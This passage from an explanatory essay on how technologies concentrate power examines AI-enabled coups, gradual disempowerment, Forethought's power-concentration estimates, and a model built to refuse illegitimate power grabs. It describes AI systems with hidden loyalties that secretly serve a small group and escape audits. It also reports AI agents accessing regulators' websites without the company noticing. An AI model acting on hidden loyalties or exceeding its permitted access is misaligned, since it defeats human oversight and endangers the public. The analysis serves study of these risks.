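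It is less certain whether AI can do all this work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at nearly every mental task, including those in the jobs they might move to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. A company could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, he thought such a model might be a year or two away, or considerably further. It would need robots to do physical work, so it could probably replace an intelligence analyst sooner than a police officer.

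But plotters may not need a fully automated army. In the coordination-game model of coups, with the payoffs used earlier, a coup succeeds if it needs fewer than 40% of the officers. Suppose an army has 1,000 equally strong units and a coup needs half of them. If each unit has a human commander, the plotters need 50% of the officers and fail. If 200 of the units are autonomous and obey the plotters, the plotters need only 300 of the other 800 officers, or 37.5%, and succeed. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how replacing a fifth of the people who could refuse might be enough.

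The last step assumes that AI systems will obey whoever controls them. If nobody solves the alignment problem, they may obey no one, which is a different danger. Even obedient systems need people to look after them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026), which summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that dictators have usually picked loyal subordinates over talented ones, because a capable general is also the most capable plotter. AI seems to offer a way to avoid that choice, but the ruler can't judge the work of the people who build, maintain and retrain it. During a revolt, an engineer who had made a deal with the rebels could delay a warning by a few hours. Russia already treats its computer specialists with care. When many of them fled in 2022, it gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised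 their mortgages.

Gunitsky is probably right that a ruler could not escape dependence on others entirely, but the number of people he depends on matters. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors theorize that a leader who needs only a few supporters, and can't easily replace them, will pay them very well and neglect everyone else. A dictator's dependence on fifty engineers would therefore protect those engineers but do little for the public, unless the engineers cared about it. AI may also come to do much of the engineers' work.

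### Three ways AI could help a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize power by using AI systems in place of human supporters. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack. The report argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that established democracies are at risk too.

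Their report describes three risk factors. The simplest is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist that military AI systems put his orders first, whatever the law said. Generals would be wary of such systems, but fear of falling behind a rival country could lead them to adopt the systems too quickly. Loyal AI systems in the civil service could help a leader watch opponents, censor the news and keep the government running through a general strike. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him, so they couldn't turn on him later.

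AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the law and the public while secretly working for a small group. They could do more damage than a single human spy, because a company can derive a whole AI workforce from a few systems, and those systems may help to build the next generation. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies pose the greatest risk here. A leader with an obedient AI workforce might be able to carry out a plot without recruiting other people, any of whom could reveal it.

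Exclusive access is a danger even if the AI has no improper loyalty. A few officials or executives might be the only people with an AI that plans, persuades and designs weapons better than any human. They could use it to build up their power until nobody could stop them.

| Risk factor | Obstacle it would remove | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | Subordinates who can refuse | Rules for how governments may use AI, and several independent suppliers |
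| Hidden loyalty | Accomplices who may talk | Audits that look for such loyalties |
| Exclusive access | Rivals with similar abilities | Sharing the best systems with several institutions |

Each remedy has a weakness. Rules on government AI will restrain a president only if someone else can enforce them. Sharing the best systems makes a coup harder, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. Audits can miss problems if the auditors have poor methods or too little access to the system.

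### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence the economy and the state in two ways. They act deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they also have influence because their work is needed. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because he earns money from his own work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI did the work, most of that income would go to the owners of AI instead, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

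People could lose power to AI systems without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose to a faster competitor, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers may fear falling behind its rivals. In a milder outcome, people might be richer than they are now and still hold elections, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. In a harsher outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

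Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, so a loss of economic power leads to a loss of political power. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account leaves out too much of how societies behave. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that it includes only feedback loops that make matters worse and none that counteract them. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology, more than choice or institutions, decides how a society is ordered. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people may or may not walk through. He also thinks conflict over AI may break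 out early, because people act on what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's work could upset politics before AI takes that work.

The English cases partly support him. The Luddites didn't stop the machines, but Parliament later limited working hours in the mills. More recently, young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to force their leaders from office (Feldstein and Joshi, *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, 2026).

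The objection is strongest for the near future. Farm labourers in 1830 could burn haystacks and Russian soldiers in 1917 could mutiny, so the people above them had reason to be afraid. People who waited to act until AI did most of the work and policing would have much less to threaten anyone with.

### The intelligence curse

Governments that live on oil money, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial preview of this. They don't need to tax their citizens much, so they have less reason to listen to what citizens want, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Some writers predict an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI neglect people in the same way.

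Suppose a country has a million workers who each earn $20,000 a year and pay a quarter of it in tax, which comes to $5 billion. Better schools would cost $1 billion a year and raise pay by 30%, which would bring in another $1.5 billion in tax. Even a ruler who cared only about revenue would build them. Now suppose AI does most of the work, pay falls to $5,000, and a tax on AI companies brings in $10 billion. The same schools would now add less than $0.4 billion in tax, so that ruler would close them, even though the government is richer than before.

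The name comes from the "resource curse", a term Richard Auty coined in 1993 because countries rich in minerals tended to do worse in the long run. The economist Krugman calls the idea "familiar though controversial". The political version, that resource wealth makes countries less democratic, is also disputed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no such effect from reliance on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil had made democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

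If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. Private companies now collect the profits from AI, and a government would have to tax those companies or take them over to get that money. Norway is another reason for caution, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So the resource curse is probably a bigger danger where citizens already have little control over their government.

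The comparison with oil may understate the danger, though, because an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and police. A ruler with enough capable AI might use the same machines for both income and policing.

### Forethought's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) tries to quantify these dangers. It was published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, and its author posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong as nonplus. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This would be a case of lock-in if nobody living under them could ever change it.

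The 23% is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, arriving this century and on someone solving the alignment problem. For anyone who doubts either condition, the chance that both are met and this outcome follows is lower. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would put that chance at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 8%.

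Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus gives them less weight mainly because the company's own government could notice the danger and step in.

The author describes these figures as a mix of "gut estimates" and a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. A model like this can keep the guesses consistent with one another, but it can't make them accurate. If a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has about a 6% chance. Raising each step's chance to 60% roughly doubles the total, to about 13%, and few people could say with confidence which input was right. There is also no past case of permanent world control to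 check the estimates against.

The ranking seems more useful than the 23%, because people can examine the claim behind it. The British Parliament reined in the East India Company only after the Company had ruled Bengal for years. A government might also act too late to control an AI company, particularly if it relied on that company for its own AI.

### How concentrated AI is today

The leading AI companies don't sell their best models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies also use AI to develop AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an issue of a weekly newsletter, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share offering documents that the company "may imminently"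 meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

Outsiders know little about this work. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading companies hold most of the knowledge about what models can do, so governments need them as partners.

Wealth from AI has also gone to relatively few people. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a calculation that the company's roughly 5,300 founders and employees held $433 billion of them at the end of that day, about as much as the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households. The comparison is striking partly because many poor households own almost nothing after debts. Several thousand shareholders with different opinions are not a small ruling group, though wealth on that scale can buy political influence.

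There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best public ones. Customers who dislike one company's terms can therefore go elsewhere, although running any large model still takes chips that few companies make. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, notes that in the wider economy no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter.

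Cotra worries that this balance won't last if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could become decisive. Suppose two companies are three months apart. If research becomes ten times faster at both, the second will still be three months behind, but those three months will contain as much progress as two and a half years do now.

Governments have gained some power over the companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In June a US export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Gunitsky notes that the company shut them off for every customer until the order was lifted on 30 June. These government powers are some evidence for the low estimate for company leaders.

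But a government that can stop a company can also force the company to serve its purposes. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the defence department a "warning shot". American controls on the companies' own conduct are much weaker. In September AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can punish anyone.

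Digital repression has also grown. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they consider AI a big factor. The rise alone can't show how much AI contributed, but AI surveillance in China shows that software can replace some police work.

### Will AI spread slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much less dramatic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI's capabilities in the laboratory matter less than how fast organisations learn to use it, a process that takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to rebuild them around the new motors. In fields such as medicine, law and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected people to stay in control through monitoring,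 audits and limits on what AI systems may access, and thought that such supervision would make up a growing share of human work. They warned that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power.

Events in 2026 have weakened parts of this view. Within Anthropic, AI's share of research leadership rose from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year. Supervision has also gone worse than its proponents hoped. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator months earlier, and the company had not noticed.

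Governments have moved more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal operations within two years, but this has yet to happen. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system that searched more than 150 government databases for corruption and flagged 8,700 officials. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. People threatened by AI can evidently still obstruct it, at least while the state needs them.

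But slow adoption would not necessarily keep power spread out. Rose Hadshar of Forethought told 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on global problems, that she expects gaps in ability and delays in deployment to leave a fairly small set of organisations with far larger AI workforces than everyone else. For example, a president whose office adopted AI in one year would have an advantage over courts and newspapers that took twenty.

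### A model that can refuse

Some developers share these fears. In his January essay, Amodei argues that autocrats can be only so repressive today because they need people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies as possible threats, and admits that this last is awkward to say as the head of an AI company. He wants democracies to have strong AI for their defence, with firm limits on using it against their own citizens.

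That advice fits poorly with Forethought's estimates, which rank an elected leader working with a top AI company as one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration. The limits would have to bind the same government that had the AI. In January Amodei favoured only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. By early December he had published a five-part plan for AI legislation, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

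Anthropic has also tried to build refusal into its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, which guides Claude's training, asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or the press can hold that person to account.

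If this worked, it would solve a problem that human soldiers have. The men of the Volynsky regiment could not safely refuse until they knew that others would too. Copies of one model would tend to respond alike, so if one refused, the rest usually would as well.

For the same reason, copies of a model would also fail in the same way. An army of different people is likely to include some who see through a false story about why an order is lawful, but a story that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive a million. A model may also see only a small part of a plan, as most workers on the Manhattan Project did.

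The training may not work either. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. The constitution covers the company's general models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built for an army or an intelligence agency might therefore lack the rule that matters most there.

A deeper difficulty is that the company writes the rules and can change them. The constitution ranks human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgement for now, because a model with mistaken values could do great harm if people couldn't correct it. Claude may decline an order, but it should not undermine legitimate efforts to retrain it or shut it down. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty model, but it means that refusal can't be the final safeguard against people who control the company. When Xu Qinxian refused to march on Beijing, the Chinese government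 had to find another general, whereas the owner of a model that refused could retrain it.

Some people object that a model should not have this power at all. The defence department already objected to the limits in Anthropic's contract, and a model that judges whether its orders are legitimate goes further than a contract. It might refuse a lawful order in an emergency. But a model that never refused would give a future president the perfectly obedient workforce that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

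Their proposal that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers would help with some of this. Plotters would have to deceive or retrain several models, and staff at each company might notice. It would help less if all the suppliers had agreed to the same terms, as the defence department wanted when it asked for "all lawful uses".

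## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Long before AI, a technology's effect on power depended on factors such as who supplied it, how many helpers its user needed, and how soon rivals had it. The table compares the seven earlier cases with AI.

| Technology | Who could own it | Whose work it made more or less necessary | What it let rulers see or seize | How fast rivals caught up | What reversed or limited the concentration |
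|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | Any farming household | More: farmers, tax collectors, clerks | Standing crops and full barns | Over centuries | Flight and epidemics, but new states usually followed |
| Tools of conquest | Crowns and chartered companies | More: local allies and soldiers | Tribute, taxes, rubber | Within decades, where people could buy guns | Parliament, mutiny, publicity |
| Cotton gin | Any planter, as it was easy to copy | More: enslaved field workers. Less: hand cleaners | Little that was new | Within a few years | Civil war |
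| Textile machines | At first cottagers, then mill owners | More: mill hands. Less: hand spinners, later weavers | Workers' hours and pace | Within a generation | Factory laws, unions, the vote |
| Rifles and railways | States | More: conscripts | Military service, and taxes on the rich | Within about a decade | Elections, where they decided who governed |
| Radio and surveillance | States, and firms that sell to them | More: informers. Less: speakers, some street police | Opinions and movements | Within a few years, for cameras | Defeat in 1945, crowds in 1989, nothing yet for cameras |
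| Atomic bomb | One government, now nine | More: scientists, until 1945. Less: mass armies | Very little | Four years | The Soviet bomb, a shortage of bombs, public opinion |
| Advanced AI | A few companies; weaker models for anyone with the chips | Less, perhaps: most workers, officials and soldiers | Messages, movements, records | Months, so far | Unknown |

No single column predicts how a case turned out. The cotton gin was cheap enough for any planter to own, but it strengthened slavery for seventy years. The atomic bomb was very expensive, and a four-year monopoly on it gave the United States little power over Stalin. The last column can also mislead, because a reversal often moved power to a new owner without spreading it. The Crown took India from the East India Company, and Belgium took the Congo from Leopold, but most Indians and Congolese were hardly more able to resist their new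 rulers.

AI may not belong in a comparison with earlier technologies. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns of an "analogy trap", arguing that the printing press, electricity and the internet strengthened people and institutions that already had power, while some AI systems now hold power themselves. But its examples include screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and an employer or a bank could still take those decisions back. The argument would be stronger if AI systems came to run so much that nobody could take back control.

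The bomb is probably the least useful comparison, because it does only one thing. *Engines of Power*, a study of technology and warfare, argues that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer change military power more deeply than single weapons do. Railways, for example, carried freight and passengers but also made it possible to feed an army of millions.

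### Orwell's rule about weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), Orwell proposed that despotism tends to flourish when the main weapon is expensive or hard to make, though he expected some exceptions. When the weapon is cheap and simple, he wrote, "the common people have a chance". He counted muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic weapons, and tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical. People could make muskets almost anywhere and smuggle rifles easily, so governments could not keep these weapons from rebels.

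Ethiopia fits the rule well, because Menelik bought rifles and kept his country independent. But a low price doesn't help people whose rulers can keep the weapon from them. In the Congo, Leopold's sentries carried rifles and cheap old guns, and the villagers they terrorised had few or none.

Orwell's rule also doesn't easily explain why governments extended the vote around 1918. The First World War was fought with heavy artillery, battleships and aircraft, which Orwell would have called tyrannical weapons, but Britain gave nearly all men the vote at the end of it. The war had also required millions of soldiers. The rule may work mainly because cheap weapons usually need many people to use them. When a weapon is expensive and still needs many people, the number of people seems to matter more than the cost.

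Orwell correctly guessed that countries with the atomic bomb would avoid using it on one another and would settle into a "cold war". But he wrongly expected the outlook for colonised peoples to become even more hopeless. By 1975 the European empires had lost nearly all their colonies, several of them to guerrillas with rifles. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he also did not consider what would happen if one of the giant states collapsed. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had thousands of nuclear weapons, but they were useless against a crowd in its own capital.

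For AI, the rule supports opposite conclusions. Very few organisations can afford to train the best models, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so a model that anyone can download looks rather like Orwell's rifle. However, every copy needs chips and electricity to run, and a person with one copy is no match for a government running a million. The price of running AI on a large scale therefore matters more than the price of obtaining a model.

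### Mumford's two kinds of technology

The American critic Lewis Mumford extended a similar idea to all technology in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964). He defined democratic technology as small-scale production that relies on human skill and animal energy and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer. Authoritarian technology began with the first kings, who organised thousands of people into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies under central command. He considered authoritarian technology powerful but unstable, and democratic technology weak but durable.

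Mumford's distinction between democratic and authoritarian techniques fits the Manhattan Project and the move from the handloom to the mill quite well. It fits grain less well. A family could grow barley by itself with simple tools, which makes barley farming democratic by his definition, but barley let kings collect taxes. Mumford listed irrigation among the authoritarian techniques, but in early Iraq the lineages dug and maintained canals under leaders who could not give them orders. The cotton gin could be small and turned by hand, but it served the plantations. Mobile phone networks are large and centrally run, but protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used them to bring down their governments.

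Mumford might not have objected to these examples, because he blamed the danger on a compulsion to control and to keep expanding the system, rather than on any particular invention. But on that view, his two categories describe how people organise their work, and an engineer can't use them to predict what a new machine will do.

His explanation of why the old system was unstable is more useful. That system depended on human parts that were "sometimes actively disobedient", and he believed automation had at last removed this weakness. That was premature in 1964, since the Soviet plotters of 1991 still needed tank crews and the Alpha unit. But he had already described what is now the central fear about AI. He also thought people would accept the new system willingly because it offered everyone a share of its goods, which he called a "magnificent bribe". This resembles the milder form of gradual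 disempowerment, in which people grow richer while losing influence.

### When rulers need people

The third general claim is that power spreads when rulers depend on cooperation. It explains the February Revolution, the failed coup of 1991 and, in part, why governments gave conscripts the vote. It also fits the finding by Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues that rulers who taxed their population broadly were less autocratic than those who got their revenue from mines or war.

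The claim fails badly on cotton and rubber, where planters and Leopold's companies needed a great many workers and lost no power over them.

The American Civil War suggests that enslaved workers had lacked a way to refuse work and survive. Planters still depended on their labor in 1862, but now a friendly army was within reach. Hundreds of thousands of people fled to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union forces. Their refusal helped destroy slavery.

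A ruler must also be unable to find replacements for people who refuse. The Chinese government found replacements in 1989. With these two conditions, the claim explains more of the cases than Orwell's rule or Mumford's division, but it is harder to apply in advance because people often can't tell whether they can refuse safely until they try.

### Picking cases to fit

Studying only technologies that concentrated power can't show how often technologies do so. If twenty out of a hundred technologies concentrated power and the other eighty spread it or made no difference, a historian who studied seven of the twenty would find concentration in every case, even though it occurred in only a fifth of the hundred.

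The charge is fair in one respect, since nobody can use these seven cases to calculate the chance that AI will concentrate power. But much of the evidence comes from comparisons within a case, where the outcome varied, and these can show how a technology shifts power. Economists compared grain regions with root regions, and villages inside the rubber concessions with villages outside. Mass armies brought real elections to some countries and not to others.

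*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* provides another check by studying a different set of cases: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. It finds a recurring pattern in how the state, firms and researchers treat one another. It predicts that the state will gain control over AI, through tools such as export controls, and that researchers will lose influence. The American export order of June 2026 fits this prediction. But all three technologies mattered to national security, so the state had unusually strong reasons to step in.

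### The printing press

Printing is a better test, because many people think of it as a technology that freed people from authority. Johann Gutenberg built his press in Mainz in about 1450, and by 1500 European printers had produced nearly eight million books. The price of a book fell by about 85%, partly because paper and ink also improved. Martin Luther attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, and within three years his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. Many Protestant pamphlets had only about eight pages, so they were cheap to reprint and easy to hide. People also read them aloud to those who could not read.

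But the Church used presses too, and was one of printers' biggest early customers. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, therefore asked whether European cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. After he allowed for geography and for differences such as city size and the presence of a bishop, a press raised the chance of being Protestant by 9 percentage points in 1560 and 11 in 1600, with no clear effect in 1530. Without those adjustments, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant, because printers had set up in large cities and cities with bishops, which tended to stay Catholic.

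This comparison could still miss things that nobody recorded, such as how many people in a city could read before printing arrived. Rubin dealt with this by using each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers kept their method of casting metal type secret, so the craft spread from Mainz through people who had worked with Gutenberg. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing, it can be used to separate the effect of the press from other causes. By this method, a press raised the chance that a city was Protestant by 52 percentage points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. In the published article, Rubin (2014) gives 29 points as the minimum for 1600.

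These effects are enormous, and there is some doubt about their exact sizes. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or were self-governing, but distance could still reflect something else, such as trade along the Rhine. When he used a different statistical model, the effect for 1600 disappeared. Most of the variation comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mainly German states, because countries such as Italy and Spain had no Protestant cities to compare. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

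Who owned the presses within a city also mattered. Dittmar and Seabold (2015) used printers' deaths as a source of chance differences in competition among printers, and found that cities with more competition were more likely to adopt the Reformation's legal institutions. So printing probably helped break the Catholic Church's monopoly on religious ideas in Germany, especially at first.

### Who gained from the Reformation

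Princes gained much of the power that the Church lost. In *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017) collected the opening and closing dates of 3,094 German monasteries and counted how many were open within 25 km of each of more than 2,200 towns. Before 1517, the number of open monasteries followed similar trends around towns that later became Protestant and towns that stayed Catholic. By 1600, it had fallen by more than two thirds around the Protestant towns and by much less around the Catholic ones.

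Protestant theologians wanted the monasteries' wealth to pay for pastors, schools and the poor. Some of it did, but in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories the ruler took a significant share, including 40% in Hesse. The ruler of Ruppin increased his share of the territory's land from 21% to 39%, and the count of East Frisia turned a monastery into a summer residence. Builders put up fewer churches and more palaces and government offices, and graduates of Protestant universities increasingly became administrators. The three economists found the same pattern in territories that became Protestant after an unexpected change of ruler, so rising prosperity or a shift in local opinion probably doesn't explain it.

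One explanation for the transfer of church wealth to princes is that it came from a bargain. A prince wanted a church to tell his subjects that he ruled by right, and as long as there was only one church, he paid for its blessing with land, tax exemptions and a share of power. Once a second church was willing to bless him for less, he could keep more for himself. The princes of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected a draft agreement that would have reserved the confiscated land for church purposes.

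Printing spread ideological power, in Mann's terms, while political power became more concentrated. It is therefore only a partial counterexample to the idea that new technology always concentrates power. The evidence is also in two parts, since Rubin measured how presses affected religion and Cantoni and colleagues measured how religion affected wealth.

The bargain also complicates the case for having several AI suppliers. Competition limits each supplier's power over the government, but it makes any supplier that refuses easier to replace, as Anthropic found.

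### Competition and choice

Technology shifts power so often that people may have little say in the matter, which is roughly what technological determinists believe. Their critics, the social constructivists, answer that a close look at the history of any technology shows people making choices. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the two views can both be right, but at different scales. Wind and thrown stones cause ripples on the water, while sea level around the world rises and falls with the moon.

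Dafoe explains the large patterns by military and economic competition. A society can ignore a new technology for a while, but if a neighbour adopts it and becomes stronger or richer, the society has to adopt it too or lose land and wealth. After enough time, most surviving societies are ones that adopted it. Societies seldom have to fight a war before adopting the technology, because governments see the danger and act early. Dafoe accepts Roland's image of technology as an open door, but adds that competition "forces us through".

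Dafoe tested the idea on Japan. From the seventeenth century, the Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking and had little to do with the outside world. (He overstates the effect when he says that Japan forgot how to make firearms, because gunsmiths went on making some.) In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and demanded trade. Within fifteen years the old government had fallen, and its successors began copying Western industry and weapons. Japan had been able to keep its earlier policies for so long partly because its islands were hard to invade.

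Competition explains well why Japan adopted steamships, railways and, in 1873, conscription, but much less about who held power afterwards. Only about one person in a hundred could vote in Japan's first national election, in 1890, and most men could not vote until after 1925. Britain and the United States used the same machines under similar pressure and had far more voters.

The atomic bomb is a harder test of Dafoe's theory than Japan, an example he chose himself. The Soviet Union copied the bomb within four years, as he would expect. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although several others could build them. South Africa dismantled the six it had, countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and most governments signed a treaty promising not to build the bomb. If Dafoe counts an alliance as another way to survive competition, his theory no longer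 predicts which technologies a country has to adopt.

Milner and Solstad also argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion. If so, governments can slow adoption by making one another feel safer, though this takes an agreement they can check. The belief that nobody can stop is also convenient for companies racing to build AI, including Dafoe's employer. This is a good reason to ask for evidence each time someone uses it as an argument, even though the belief may be true.

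### How past concentrations ended

Revolts succeeded mostly when soldiers or police would not shoot, as in Petrograd in 1917 and Leipzig in 1989. The Luddites and Nat Turner's rebels faced soldiers or militiamen who obeyed orders. AI threatens people's ability to refuse more than it threatens any other check on power, because it could replace both striking workers and the forces that police protesters.

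Rivals limited how far a power could reach, but they seldom helped its own subjects. The Soviet bomb ended the American nuclear monopoly without making any Soviet citizen freer. Outside armies did end Nazi rule. Rivalry still limits AI companies, though that may not last if AI speeds up research. If one group ever controlled the whole world, no outside army would be left to end its rule.

Laws were slow to limit the power of railways. In the 1870s many American farmers could reach a market by only one railway, which often charged them more for a short journey than it charged others for a long one on routes where railways competed. Several states capped the rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate traffic that crossed its borders. Congress created a federal commission the next year, but the courts decided that it had no power to set rates, and it gained that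 power only in 1906. The law could still help farmers by then because railways worked much as they had in 1876 and could not move their tracks abroad, whereas AI can change more in thirty months than railways did in those thirty years.

Publicity helped to end Leopold's rule, but it depended on witnesses and photographs. A ruler who replaced clerks and sentries with AI would face fewer potential witnesses, and could dismiss a real photograph as a fake. But AI would also make it much easier for someone like Morel to search shipping records. It is hard to tell which effect will be larger.

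Cost limited even people who had no other reason to stop. The United States sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and the Stasi had to slow its hiring when money ran short. AI is expensive to develop, which keeps the number of owners small, but once an owner has the system and the chips, watching one more person costs very little.

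## Why concentrated power is wrong, and the case for it

These cases prove that concentrated power is wrong only if we add a moral premise. Hume observed that writers on morality describe how things are and then say how they ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first. A cotton planter could have accepted every figure about crops, prices and whippings and still have thought slavery was right. To show him that it was wrong, a critic also needed a premise such as that nobody may own another person.

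History can supply evidence for other premises. If someone objects to one-man rule because such rulers are often cruel, historians can check how often they are. History can also make harms vivid, as when photographs from the Congo moved people who would never have read a shipping record. But vivid evidence can mislead because it leaves out the harms a strong ruler prevented, such as a civil war.

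People have given four different reasons for thinking concentrated power is wrong, and someone who rejects one can still accept the others.

### The kind master

A slaveholder might never whip anyone and let his slaves spend their days much as they please, but the law still allows him to whip them tomorrow, for any reason or none. Many philosophers have held that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, these slaves enjoy a good measure of freedom, which many people find hard to believe.

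The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that this view of freedom is mistaken. In 1997 he proposed "freedom as non-domination" instead. Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not it is used. It can come from a government or from private people, so the argument applies to a company as well as to a state:

1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere with them whenever he likes, even if he never does.
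2. A small group with unchecked power over everyone else can interfere with them whenever it likes.
3. It is wrong to keep people unfree in this way when there is an alternative.
4. So no small group should have such power, however kind its members are.

The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reject the first premise. They think freedom depends on how likely interference is, and Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could enslave his neighbours but prefers to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to call the neighbours unfree. Pettit's supporters can answer that a master's kindness usually has conditions. If his slaves avoid whippings by flattering him and never complaining, the risk is low partly because they have learned to please him. Kramer and Carter can accept this, since a slave who can't complain without risking a whipping has lost an option. The two sides disagree only about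 a master who would be kind whatever his slaves did. But the slaves can't be sure he is such a man, and a less kind son may inherit them.

In 2017 Thomas Simpson raised a problem for the second premise. A ruler is kept in check by other people, such as judges and soldiers, and if they can join together to stop him, they could also join together to oppress anyone else. If the mere possibility of interference makes us unfree, then everyone is always unfree, whether or not a small group rules. Pettit and Frank Lovett replied that a crowd that might form is not yet anyone's master, because its members would first have to organise. This is a good reply, since even soldiers who hate a ruler find it hard to act together, while a small group with obedient AI systems would not have that difficulty.

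The third premise has exceptions. Parents have great power over small children, but the law limits what parents may do, and their power ends when the children grow up. Some adults might gladly accept a kind ruler who made them rich, but they would also be choosing for neighbours who had refused, and none of them could undo the choice later.

### What unchecked rulers do

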